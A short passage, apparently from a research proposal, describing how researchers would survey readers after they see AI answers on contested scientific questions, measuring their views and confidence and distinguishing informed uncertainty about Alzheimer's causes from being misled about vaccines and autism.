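Afterwards the researchers would ask readers what share of experts hold each view, why the dissenters disagree, and what they would decide. They should record which side readers take and how strongly they believe it, as *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) does for answers that differ in detail and confidence. A reader who still thinks amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's, but is less sure after reading about infections, may have understood the answer correctly, but a reader who becomes less sure that vaccines don't cause autism has been misled.
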